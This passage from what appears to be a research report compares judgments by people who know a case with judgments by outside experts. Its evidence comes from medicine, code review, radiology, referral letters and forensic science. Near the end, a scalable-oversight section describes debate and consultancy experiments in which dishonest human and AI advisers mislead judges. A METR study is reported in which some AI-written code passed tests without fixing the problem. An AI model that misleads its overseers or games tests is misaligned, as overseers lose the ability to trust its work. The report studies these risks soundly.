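This trial also tests dividing the judgment between two people. In standard care, the primary care doctor could know the patient and the hospitalist knew hospital medicine, but no one person had both kinds of knowledge. In the simple model, two people who each answer the questions they can answer do as well as one person who knows everything. The Chicago patients did worse with two doctors, perhaps because some problems can be seen only by combining both kinds of knowledge, or because facts got lost between the clinic and the ward.

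Comprehensive Care Physicians have far fewer patients than a typical primary care doctor and tend to give them longer appointments, which could also explain the reduction in admissions. Patients in both groups received a new doctor when they joined, so the Comprehensive Care Physician was at first a stranger. If knowledge of the patient prevented admissions, the benefit should have grown as the doctor learned more, but the reported reduction was already 22% after three months. Very sick patients see their doctors often, so a doctor may learn a good deal about them in three months, though less than in ten years.

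The University of Chicago is now comparing the programme with an arrangement in which patients have separate doctors in and out of hospital, but nurses and social workers coordinate the care of those at highest risk. The university aims to recruit 3,000 people for the trial. If the coordinators achieve the same results, that would suggest the problem with standard care was poor communication and that one doctor doesn't need to know everything.

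### Specialists and single diseases

The evidence for expertise is strongest in studies of a single disease. Smetana, Landon and Bindman (2007) reviewed 49 such studies that compared specialists with generalists. Specialists' patients did better in 24, generalists' patients did better in 4, and 13 found no difference. In the other 8, the result depended on the outcome measured or on the doctor's experience.

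Many of the 24 studies are weak evidence for specialist training. Smetana and colleagues checked whether each study considered four features of the doctor or practice that could affect the results, such as experience and computer support. Studies that favoured specialists considered these features in 3% of possible instances, compared with 15% in studies that found no difference or favoured generalists. A clinic that attracts specialists may also have better equipment or more nurses, and if a study ignores these, their benefits will appear to come from the specialists.

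One way to reduce this problem is to compare specialists within a single hospital. *Relevant vs non-relevant subspecialist for patients hospitalised in internal medicine* compares patients whose doctor specialised in their illness with patients whose doctor specialised in something else. Deaths and readmissions were somewhat lower with the relevant specialist, but the differences were not statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers had no measure of how severe each illness was.

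Specialists can also have expertise in the wrong field for a patient's illness. *Specialty Care Use in US Patients with Chronic Diseases* summarises an earlier review, which found that specialists were better equipped to treat conditions such as heart attacks, depression and HIV, but also more likely to order unnecessary tests. In psychiatry, *Getting a balance between generalisation and specialisation in mental health services* cites evidence that specialists "pull" cases towards their own specialism. This does little harm when the diagnosis is already known. Studies of single conditions select patients with a known diagnosis, so they show specialists at their best and leave out patients whose illness turned out to be outside the specialist's field.

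### Does knowing the patient speed up a cancer diagnosis?

The time it takes to diagnose cancer reflects a doctor's judgment more directly than survival does, and knowing the patient could plausibly shorten or lengthen it. A doctor who knows a patient well may notice that she is more tired than usual, or may attribute her tiredness to the depression she has had for years.

Ridd, Santos Ferreira and colleagues (2015), in *Patient–doctor continuity and diagnosis of cancer*, studied the records of about 18,500 patients of English general practices who had breast, bowel or lung cancer. For each patient, they found the doctor who first recorded a possible symptom and calculated what share of the patient's appointments over two years had been with that doctor. They then compared this share with the number of days from the symptom to the diagnosis.

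Overall, continuity made almost no difference to how long patients waited for a diagnosis. Each increase of 10 percentage points in continuity was associated with a 1% longer wait for bowel cancer, a delay of about a week at most. There was no association for breast or lung cancer. Ridd and colleagues also separated the appointments before the first symptom from those after it. Patients who had seen the same doctor more often before the symptom were diagnosed slightly later with bowel and lung cancer. Those who kept seeing that doctor afterwards were diagnosed earlier, by up to 14 days for bowel cancer and 18 days for lung cancer.

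A doctor learns different things before and after the first symptom. Years of earlier appointments supply explanations for a new cough, such as the patient's bronchitis or her tendency to worry. *Building the case for the use of gut feelings in cancer referrals* cites research in which GPs' opinion of a patient's personality influenced whether they acted on the patient's concerns. *Progress with relationship continuity 2012* discusses the suggestion that early reassurance from a trusted doctor makes patients slower to return when a symptom persists. Appointments after the first symptom, by contrast, let the doctor see that the cough hasn't gone away. In *What would primary care practitioners do differently after a delayed cancer diagnosis?*, practitioners who looked back on delayed diagnoses likewise stressed active follow-up and continuity.

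Continuity after the symptom may speed up diagnosis less than it seems to. A patient whose diagnosis takes longer has more time to end up with a different doctor, so slow diagnosis may itself reduce continuity. Ridd and colleagues adjusted for the number of appointments, which helps but may not remove the problem.

A more basic limitation is that everyone in the study had cancer. Most people with a cough or tiredness don't, and a doctor who knows them may be good at recognising this and sparing them a scan. The study didn't include these correct decisions, so it measures how quickly doctors recognise cancer in patients they know, but not how often they are right about whether a patient has it.

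### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in how much each decision depended on the individual patient. A breast lump calls for a referral in almost anyone. In Ridd and colleagues' study, 94% of the women with breast cancer first came with a high-risk sign such as a lump, and doctors referred 87% on the same day. General medical knowledge was enough, so it isn't surprising that familiarity did not affect how soon these women received a diagnosis. Only 8% of the lung cancer patients first came with a high-risk symptom. The others had complaints such as a cough or chest pain, where the doctor's knowledge of the patient could improve or worsen the decision.

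Single-disease studies resemble the breast lump. Their patients share a known condition, and much of good care is the same for all of them, so *g* is high and one would expect specialists to do well. The elderly patients in Stevens and colleagues' study often had several illnesses at once. A doctor deciding whether such a patient can go home has to know how well the patient managed before falling ill and who could help now. Apart from the raw death rates, the patients' own doctors and hospitalists differed most on this decision. After adjustment, patients treated by their own doctors had 14% higher odds of going home than hospitalists' patients, with no significant increase in readmissions.

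An AI system's drafts could be sorted in the same way. If a draft proposes the standard treatment for a newly diagnosed infection in an otherwise healthy adult, a specialist who has never met the patient should be a good judge of it. The plan to restart four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old is more like the decision about going home. In such cases the medical evidence, though confounded, supports giving familiarity at least as much weight as expertise, provided the doctor uses what she knows about the patient to notice changes rather than explain them away.

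## Evidence from code review

Software teams keep unusually full records of people's judgments. Before a change goes into a shared codebase, its author usually uploads it to a review tool and asks one or more colleagues to check it. The tool shows them the old and new versions of each file side by side. The reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises or defends the change, until the reviewers approve it or the author gives up. The tool records who wrote each line, who commented on it and what the author did next.

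Code review records let researchers count how often a reviewer has worked on a file before. General skill is much harder to measure because the records cover only one codebase, so a programmer with twenty years' experience elsewhere looks like a beginner on her first day. Most of what these studies call "experience" or "expertise" is case context, ranging from familiarity with a single file to familiarity with a whole project. Because nearly all the reviewers are working programmers, the studies can show how much context helps people who are already fairly skilled, but not whether an amateur who knows the code judges it better than a skilled programmer who doesn't.

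### Reviewers who have seen the file before

In the largest study, *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird analysed about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five Microsoft projects. They asked seven developers to rate comments on their own recent changes, then labelled another 844 comments themselves. They used these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorted the remaining comments into useful and not useful. The classifier relied most on whether the programmer later changed code within one line of the comment, and in tests it was wrong about 17% of the time.

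People who had reviewed a file before made useful comments 65–71% of the time, depending on the project, compared with 32–37% for people reviewing it for the first time. The rate rose until a reviewer had seen the file about five times, then levelled off at 70–80%. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, give similar figures for Microsoft: 33% for reviewers new to that part of the codebase and about 67% by their third review.

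If reviewers really learn this quickly, a skilled outsider could pick up much of the necessary context in a few reviews, whereas a doctor may need years to get to know a patient. But some of the improvement may come from selection, because authors usually choose their reviewers and may not ask back someone whose first comments were unhelpful.

Having edited the file before helped less than having reviewed it. At Bing, 71% of comments from reviewers who had edited the file were useful, compared with 60% from those who hadn't. At Exchange, the figures were 63% and 62%. Reviewers who had edited the file ten times did no better than those who had edited it once. The difference is probably small because most reviewers who had never edited the file already knew it from earlier reviews. Their comments were useful 60–67% of the time, far more often than those of first-time reviewers, so most of these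 comments must have come from people who had reviewed the file before.

Most of the gap can't be due to first-time reviewers being new employees. In four of the five projects, new employees' comments were useful about 60% of the time, rising to 66–70% after a year. Reviewers from other teams did very slightly better than those on the author's team. Knowing the code seems to have helped more than knowing the author or the company.

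The 873 Microsoft programmers whom Bacchelli and Bird surveyed for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) gave a similar account. Most (91%) said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they typically described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. They also thought that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. This may be why only 14% of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified were about defects, although finding them was the programmers' main reason for reviewing code.

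### What counts as a useful comment

The Mayo Clinic study treated the diagnosis made by doctors new to the patient as the truth. Bosu and colleagues instead used the reaction of the code's author, who knows the context, as their reference standard. An author may dismiss a stranger's warning because she and her usual reviewers share a blind spot. She may also give in to a senior colleague who is wrong. Czerwonka and colleagues note that people's standing in the team influences review outcomes.

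The developers Bosu and colleagues interviewed did not count a reviewer's question as useful if the reviewer asked it only to understand the code. Someone new to a file probably asks more of these questions, which would lower their usefulness score. But asking is a sensible response to missing context, and the dietitians who wanted an AI system to ask follow-up questions were responding in a similar way.

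The share of useful comments also leaves out what a reviewer missed, so approving a serious bug without comment doesn't affect the score. If one reviewer makes 10 comments, 7 of them useful, and another makes 30, 15 of them useful, the first scores higher (70% against 50%) even though the second made more than twice as many useful comments.

Every two months, staff at Samsung's research institute in Bangladesh rated all the code review comments to choose the best reviewer. They rarely had time to look at the code and relied mainly on the discussion. *Using a Balanced Scorecard to Identify Opportunities to Improve Code Review Effectiveness* (Hasan, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated model that was about 25% more accurate than these raters. The raters lacked context, but they were also in a hurry and had no guidelines, so the lack of context may explain only part of their errors.

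### A project where knowing the file didn't help

Bosu reached a different result in a later study with Turzo, *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (2023). They examined 2,500 comments from Nova, a large project in the open-source community OpenDev. Two researchers sorted the comments into 18 categories and judged from the code author's response whether each had been useful. Comments that weren't useful scored 0. A useful comment received the average rating developers had given to examples of its category, such as 4.5 out of 5 for a missing check on input and 2.7 for spacing and layout. Turzo and Bosu then estimated how each of 15 characteristics of the reviewer and the change was related to the score, holding the others constant.

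| Reviewer's background | Microsoft | Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Has reviewed the file before | Useful about twice as often | No significant association |
| Has written or edited part of the file | Useful more often, by 1–11 percentage points | No significant association |
| Has written more code across the project | Not reported | Slightly higher score |
| Has been there longer | Useful more often in four of five projects, mostly because of gains in the first year | Slightly lower score |
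| Is close to the author | Almost no difference between teams | Slightly lower score for frequent review partners |

Turzo and Bosu call the third row "coding experience", but they measured it by counting the files a reviewer had submitted to this codebase. The row therefore shows that knowing the project helps, and is not evidence about general programming skill. They attribute the lower score for longer service to casual contributors who joined years ago and had written little. Frequent review partners may overlook an author's usual strengths, which would be a form of bias.

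The Nova study was large enough to detect an effect like Microsoft's. A useful comment on Nova scored about 3.7 on average. If knowing the file raised the share of useful comments from 35% to 68%, the average score would rise by about 1.2 points. Turzo and Bosu's 95% confidence interval puts the gain from ten times as many earlier reviews of a file at 0.09 points or less. Their method assumes steady gains, so it would understate a sudden improvement after the first review, but probably not by this much.

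One possible reason for the conflict is that Turzo and Bosu held project experience constant. Someone who has written a lot of Nova's code also knows many of its files, so Turzo and Bosu may have counted some of the benefit of knowing a file as a benefit of knowing the project. Bosu and colleagues used no such controls, so their figures for knowing a file include the effects of everything that tends to go with it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because project experience had only a small effect in Nova too. A tenfold increase in submitted files was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, and all 15 characteristics together explained less than 3% of the variation in scores.

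The score may be a better explanation. A third of the comments were about documentation, and a useful one scored 3.6, almost as much as a comment that exposed a logical error (3.7). A stranger can often see that an explanation in the code is unclear. In the model's terms, *g* is high for such comments, so we would not expect context to help much.

The two groups of first-time reviewers may also have differed. Microsoft's teams often have newcomers review code before letting them change it. Open-source contributors can often choose what they review, and may avoid files they don't understand.

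Context did seem to matter when Turzo and Bosu looked at the type of comment instead of its score. Reviewers who had written more of the file were more likely to point out a functional defect than to start a discussion. Reviewers with more experience of the project raised fewer false alarms relative to real defects. Both results suggest that people who know the code notice different things, even if the average score hardly reflects this.

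### Defects that reviewers missed

Defects that appear after release are a better test, because they don't depend on whether the author liked a comment. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied six releases of Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source systems. For each module, the researchers calculated each developer's share of the recent changes and of the reviewing. They treated developers with no more than 5% of either as lacking expertise in the module, although this measures familiarity, not training. Modules where more of the contributors lacked this expertise were more likely to have defects after release, even after controlling for the module's size and how much it had changed.

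This supports the Microsoft results, but because of the 5% threshold, a high proportion of unfamiliar contributors may partly reflect how many people work on a module. The shares add up to 100%, so at most 19 people can each have written more than 5% of the changes, and at most 19 can each have done more than 5% of the reviewing. In a module with 100 contributors, at least 62 must therefore count as unfamiliar, however well they know it. Modules with many contributors may also have more defects for other reasons, such as poor coordination.

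Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The researchers identified the missed flaws by tracing later security fixes back to the code changes that introduced the flaws.

Reviewers who had often worked with the same author were more likely to catch a flaw, the opposite of what one would expect from Nova. The researchers were surprised to find that reviewers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss one. The busiest reviewers may have less time for each change or get the hardest ones. A count of past reviews measures workload as well as experience, so this is weak evidence that experience makes people worse reviewers.

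The type of flaw also mattered. Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, but more often missed those that required understanding more of the code, such as errors in how the system manages authentication. A security specialist who had never seen the project could probably find the buffer error, but would also have to know how distant parts of the system fit together to find the authentication flaw. Similarly, neither the pharmacologist nor the daughter alone could see the danger of combining warfarin with St John's wort.

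Reviewers may miss some flaws because they aren't looking for them, even though they know enough to find them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an experiment in which researchers told developers to focus on security while reviewing. The results suggested that such instructions can prompt developers to find flaws.

### Maintainers and AI-written changes

All of these studies concern code written entirely or mostly by people. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how maintainers judge code written by AI. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, where an AI system succeeds if its change passes automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. Most of the pull requests had passed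 the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written it.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time received an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

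Maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes were poorly written, such as those that were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the code, and some didn't properly fix the original problem. GPT-5's changes had more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's often failed to fix the problem even though they passed the tests.

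The study compares maintainers' judgments with test results, so it can't separate their familiarity with the project from their programming skill. Any good programmer might notice that a change is long-winded or doesn't work. A maintainer has a clearer advantage when a change breaks an unwritten convention or affects a distant part of the project. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to give the same changes to equally skilled programmers who had never worked on the project. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed AI-written code, but the tasks were much larger. The human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with 17 in the maintainer study, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to who reviewed the code.

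The 68% figure is also a reason not to treat a maintainer's decision as the truth. Nearly a third of the time, a maintainer rejected a change that the same project had once accepted. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since a project's standards can change and the maintainers were reviewing old problems without their usual automated checks. Many were about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers thought the human-written changes were 90% of the way to being ready to merge.

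The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming since then. The models also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human programmers can usually revise their code after feedback. The 24-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how maintainers would judge current models.

### Less attention for each change

Even a reviewer who knows the code well has to find time to read the change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked developers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

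| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. On these figures, the company's reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, and the number with no written human comment roughly quadrupled.

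The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. After AI-written changes, authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks. This is some evidence that many changes don't need careful review by any human, even one who knows the code. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and any effect on how easy the code is to maintain. The researchers also did not record whether the reviewers knew the files, so the study can't show whether the company used its most knowledgeable people where they were most needed.

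Reviewers' attention seems to have declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers now make about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. Comments also declined on changes with no trace of AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more AI-written code. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded, which could hide a benefit from using it.

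AI also changes what a reviewer can learn from the author. At Microsoft, reviewers who didn't understand a change often asked its author about it. This works less well if an AI agent wrote the change and the person who submitted it barely knows the project. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 61% of respondents described low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as a problem, and 26% called them a major one. The maintainer may be the only person involved who knows the codebase, so an outside expert who reviewed such a pull request in the maintainer's place would have nobody to ask.

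## Whether the facts of a case can be handed to an expert

An outside expert would have less need to ask someone about the case if the relevant facts were already written down. In the simple model, suppose the context holder can assess a quarter of general soundness, and soundness and fit contribute equally to quality. The expert then becomes the better judge once a letter lets them assess more than a quarter of the fit. If soundness contributes only 30% of quality, the letter has to let them assess more than 68%. The argument for experts therefore depends on how much letters, forms and conversations convey, and on what experts do with the facts they receive.

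### Reading scans with and without the patient's history

Radiologists usually work from an image and a short request written by the doctor who saw the patient. To test whether the request helps, researchers can show them the same images twice, weeks or months apart, including the patient's history only once. Loy and Irwig concluded in a 2004 review that this information made readings more accurate. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a review of 20 studies, 16 of which looked at accuracy. The size of the benefit varied widely.

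| What radiologists read | What they learned about the patient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays of injured limbs | Exactly where it hurt | Correct readings rose from 72% to 80% |
| Foot X-rays with subtle fractures | A drawing that marked the pain | Fractures detected rose from 67% to 73% |
| Various X-rays | The request and the patient's chart | AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.84 |
| CT scans of the head | Everything known when the doctor ordered the scan | Accuracy rose by 3.3% |
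| Chest X-rays | A general history | No significant difference |

AUC is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal image more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the two studies of injuries, a single fact helped because it showed the radiologist where to look. A general history didn't do that, which may be why it didn't help the readers of chest X-rays. The studies were of moderate quality at best, with a median score of 4 on a nine-point checklist, and only one had a control group.

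In a much larger experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with the patient's history, with AI predictions, and with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 AI system that uses only the image. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of two kinds of abnormality. The reference standard was the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

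The history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the standard by 4.0%. That distance was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement was less than one percentage point. The AI predictions did not improve the estimates on average, although CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They helped when CheXpert was confident that an abnormality was absent and made the estimates worse when it was unsure. The history contained facts that were not in the image, whereas CheXpert's predictions were based on the same image the radiologists saw. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists wrongly treated these predictions as independent evidence and also gave them too little weight.

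The 4.0% figure may understate what context can do. None of the patients had earlier X-rays for comparison, and some doctors' notes contained almost nothing, so there was often little context to give the radiologists. However, the five specialists had seen the histories when they set the standard, which favours radiologists who saw them too. The results were similar when the researchers built the standard from other participants' readings instead.

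Outside experiments, the benefit can be hard to see. AuntMinnie's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* describes a review of more than 800 cases in which poor histories were not associated with more errors or more serious ones. The researchers think that doctors write longer histories for complicated patients, whose scans are also easier to misread. The benefit may also depend on the radiologist's experience. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, two experienced radiologists gained less from clinical information than a trainee did, but three readers are too few to be sure.

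### Counting the same fact twice

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* describes a less obvious flaw in comparisons of readings with and without a history. Suppose a patient's history alone gives the right diagnosis 70% of the time. A radiologist who ignored the scan and repeated what the history suggested would also be right 70% of the time, but would tell the referring doctor nothing she didn't already know. If she then combines the report with the history, she counts the history twice and becomes too confident. The article proposes a fairer test, which compares the accuracy of the history and the reading taken together when the reader knew the history and when the reader did not.

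By the same reasoning, a pharmacologist who has the final say on an AI system's medication plan needs the patient's history, but one who only advises the family doctor may be more useful without it.

### What referral letters leave out

In an experiment, the researcher makes sure the expert receives the case history, but in practice it may not arrive. *Referral and Consultation Communication Between Primary Care and Specialist Physicians* (O'Malley and Reschovsky, 2011) reports a 2008 survey of 4,720 American doctors. In it, 69% of primary care doctors said they always or mostly sent specialists the patient's history and the reason for the referral, but only 35% of specialists said they always or mostly received them. The survey did not match senders with recipients, so it can't show whether the letters were lost, arrived too late or were never written.

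Electronic records have not solved the problem. *Communication Gaps Persist Between Primary Care and Specialist Physicians* (Timmins, Kern and colleagues, 2022) reports that 78% of primary care doctors, asked the same question in 2019, said they always or mostly sent the information. These doctors worked in practices with relatively advanced record systems, and nobody asked the specialists what they had received. A tool designed for referrals may help more. Gandhi, Keating and Ditmore (2008) found that specialists received information before the visit in 62% of cases at a practice with such a tool and 12% at a practice without one.

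A referral letter that arrives may still lack information the specialist needs. In *Quality and continuity of information between primary care physicians and rheumatologists*, Wong, Tu and colleagues (2019) examined the letters for 2,430 patients in Ontario whose doctors referred them to a specialist in joint disease.

| What the letter mentioned | Share of letters |
|---|---|
| Reason for the referral | 99% |
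| Part of the body affected | 65% |
| Medicines | 57% |
| Medical history | 55% |
| How long the symptoms had lasted | 50% |
| Patient's work | 13% |
| Morning stiffness, present or absent | 9% |
| Effect on daily life | 8% |

Nearly every doctor explained why the patient was coming, but few described how the illness affected her life. Some may have attached a printed summary of the record, which Wong and colleagues could not see. The count also doesn't show how often a missing fact mattered, but one study in Castillo and colleagues' review gives some idea. Its researchers compared 315 scan requests with the doctors' notes on the same patients, and judged that missing or wrong information could have affected the reading of the scan in 43% of cases.

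In *Defining a theoretical framework for a quality referral*, Osman, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 54 studies from many countries. In one British study, at least 95% of referrals to mental health services gave a reason. In an Australian study of referrals for digestive illness, fewer than 10% described a physical examination. Doctors often did not record what the patient wanted, and in another Australian study they often did not mention that refugee women needed an interpreter.

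Referring doctors leave out details partly from lack of time and partly from lack of specialist knowledge. A family doctor who doesn't know that long-lasting morning stiffness points to inflammation in the joints has no reason to ask about it or to put it in a letter. To choose the right facts, the sender needs some of the recipient's expertise. This makes handing over a case harder than the length of a letter suggests, and it helps explain why letters convey the reason for a referral much more reliably than the details.

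### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Research on scalable oversight has studied handover under more controlled conditions, though rarely by that name. In several experiments, a judge answers a question about a short story that only the judge's advisers have read. The researchers call the advisers experts, but their advantage is having the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the same 19 people, mostly students from a university debating team, served as advisers on some stories and judges on others, so the advisers as a group were no more skilled than the judges. In this report's terms, the advisers were context holders, and the experiment tested how well they could pass on what they had read.

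The questions concerned science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The researchers chose ones that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. Each had one correct and one incorrect answer. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and both answers, and stated how likely each answer was to be correct.
2. Two debaters, one assigned to each answer, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. A statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so the judge knew that they were accurate.
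3. The judge revised the probabilities, and could ask questions and either stop or pay a small penalty for another round.
4. If the judge continued, the debaters answered the judge and each other, and the judge decided again.

In consultancy, the judge talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per round, which kept the total the same.

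In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of stories with AI advisers and a fixed three rounds. They tested both human and AI judges. In the table, the results with human advisers come from Michael and colleagues, and the rest come from Khan and colleagues.

| Help for the judge | Human judges, human advisers | Human judges, AI advisers | AI judges, AI advisers |
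|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| Access to the whole story | About 92.5% (estimate) | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

With human debaters, judges closed 80% of the gap between guessing and the estimated accuracy ceiling (34 of 42.5 percentage points) after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. With consultancy, they closed 56% of the gap and saw more of the text (5.8%). A judge can therefore do well with very little of the context if someone who has all of it picks out the right part.

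Picking out the important evidence is difficult even for people who are trying to win. In 46% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. A family doctor who writes a referral letter is more like the honest consultant, because the doctor isn't trying to deceive anyone.

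Debate has not always helped. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave judges who had not read the full text one written argument for each answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but short extracts that someone else had selected from the text did. This result favours giving judges facts rather than a case for one conclusion. Later debates run by Michael and colleagues worked better, perhaps because the judge could ask questions and the debaters could reply. Still, a quarter of their debates that ended in a mistake had stopped after one round.

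These results are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to AI systems. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as an adviser and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations and argued badly for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive AI debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive AI consultants made them less accurate. Today's models are far more capable than those in both studies, so neither study can show whether these trends have continued.

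Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) also questioned the comparison in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. A judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in a consultancy hears it only half the time, so debate would be expected to win. They propose measuring how much better an adviser scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in their scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or 0.29. In a small test on 100 school maths problems, where the advisers were stronger models and some had a calculator, debate still came out ahead, and consultancy did worse than giving the judge no adviser. Other researchers, including Kenton and colleagues, have studied debates in which the judge has the same material as the advisers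 but less skill.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object that a judge with no help has less information than a judge who hears a debate, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the merits of debate. But that difference in information is what matters when asking whether facts can be handed over. A greater limitation is that the story contains everything the judge needs. Michael and colleagues note that when a real user asks an ambiguous question, the right answer can depend on the user's situation, values and reasons for asking, which the advisers would have to infer or ask about. Their judges also began with no strong opinion, whereas a pharmacologist reading a plan for a heart patient would have one and might be slower to change her mind.

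### When the facts mislead

Some facts influence experts more than they should. The best-known evidence comes from forensic science. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real case some years earlier. The examiners didn't know this, and a colleague told them that the prints came from the case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. Three of the five said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one gave the same answer as before.

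Five examiners is a very small sample, and the experiment had no comparison group to show how often examiners change their minds without a misleading story. A later study by Dror and Hampikian also suggests that knowing about a case can sway experts. The original analysts in a rape case, who knew about the case, had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. Of these, 12 excluded the suspect, 4 found the evidence inconclusive and 1 agreed with the original conclusion.

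Radiologists can be influenced in the same way. In one experiment that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, a history that hinted at the abnormality raised the share that radiologists found from 38% to 84%. The radiologists also reported nine abnormalities that weren't there, all suggested by the history. In another, the request contained wrong information in five cases, and three of the reports became less accurate after the radiologists read it. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues had 33 radiologists look for nodules on chest X-rays, and histories that led them to expect disease made them report too much of it. In a study described by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists who had more clinical information raised more false alarms in the part of the lung it pointed to and fewer elsewhere, and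 their accuracy for whole cases did not change.

Forensic scientists have a remedy called sequential unmasking. The analyst sees the suspect's DNA profile or fingerprints only after examining the evidence from the crime scene and recording what it shows. Any other information the analyst needs follows in a fixed order. Later versions also limit how far the analyst can revise the first judgment, or require a written reason for revising it. Nobody has to withhold relevant facts permanently, and reviewers can see which fact changed the analyst's mind.

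Another study that Castillo and colleagues reviewed gives a reason for caution about this remedy. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their accuracy score was 0.675 without a history and 0.745 when they read the history first. When they received the history only after viewing the image, the score was 0.693, not significantly better than with no history. A history that shows readers where to look seems to lose most of its value if they get it after viewing the image.

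Separating facts from conclusions can reconcile the two fields. The expert should first see the facts that help them decide what to examine, such as that a patient takes a herbal remedy or that her left wrist hurts. Information that suggests what answer to expect, such as that the family doctor dislikes the plan or that the police have a confession, can wait until the expert has recorded a view. Many facts do both. A doctor who writes "cough, suspected pneumonia" has given a symptom and a conclusion together, and a form with separate boxes would let the radiologist read the symptom first.

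### Which facts transfer well

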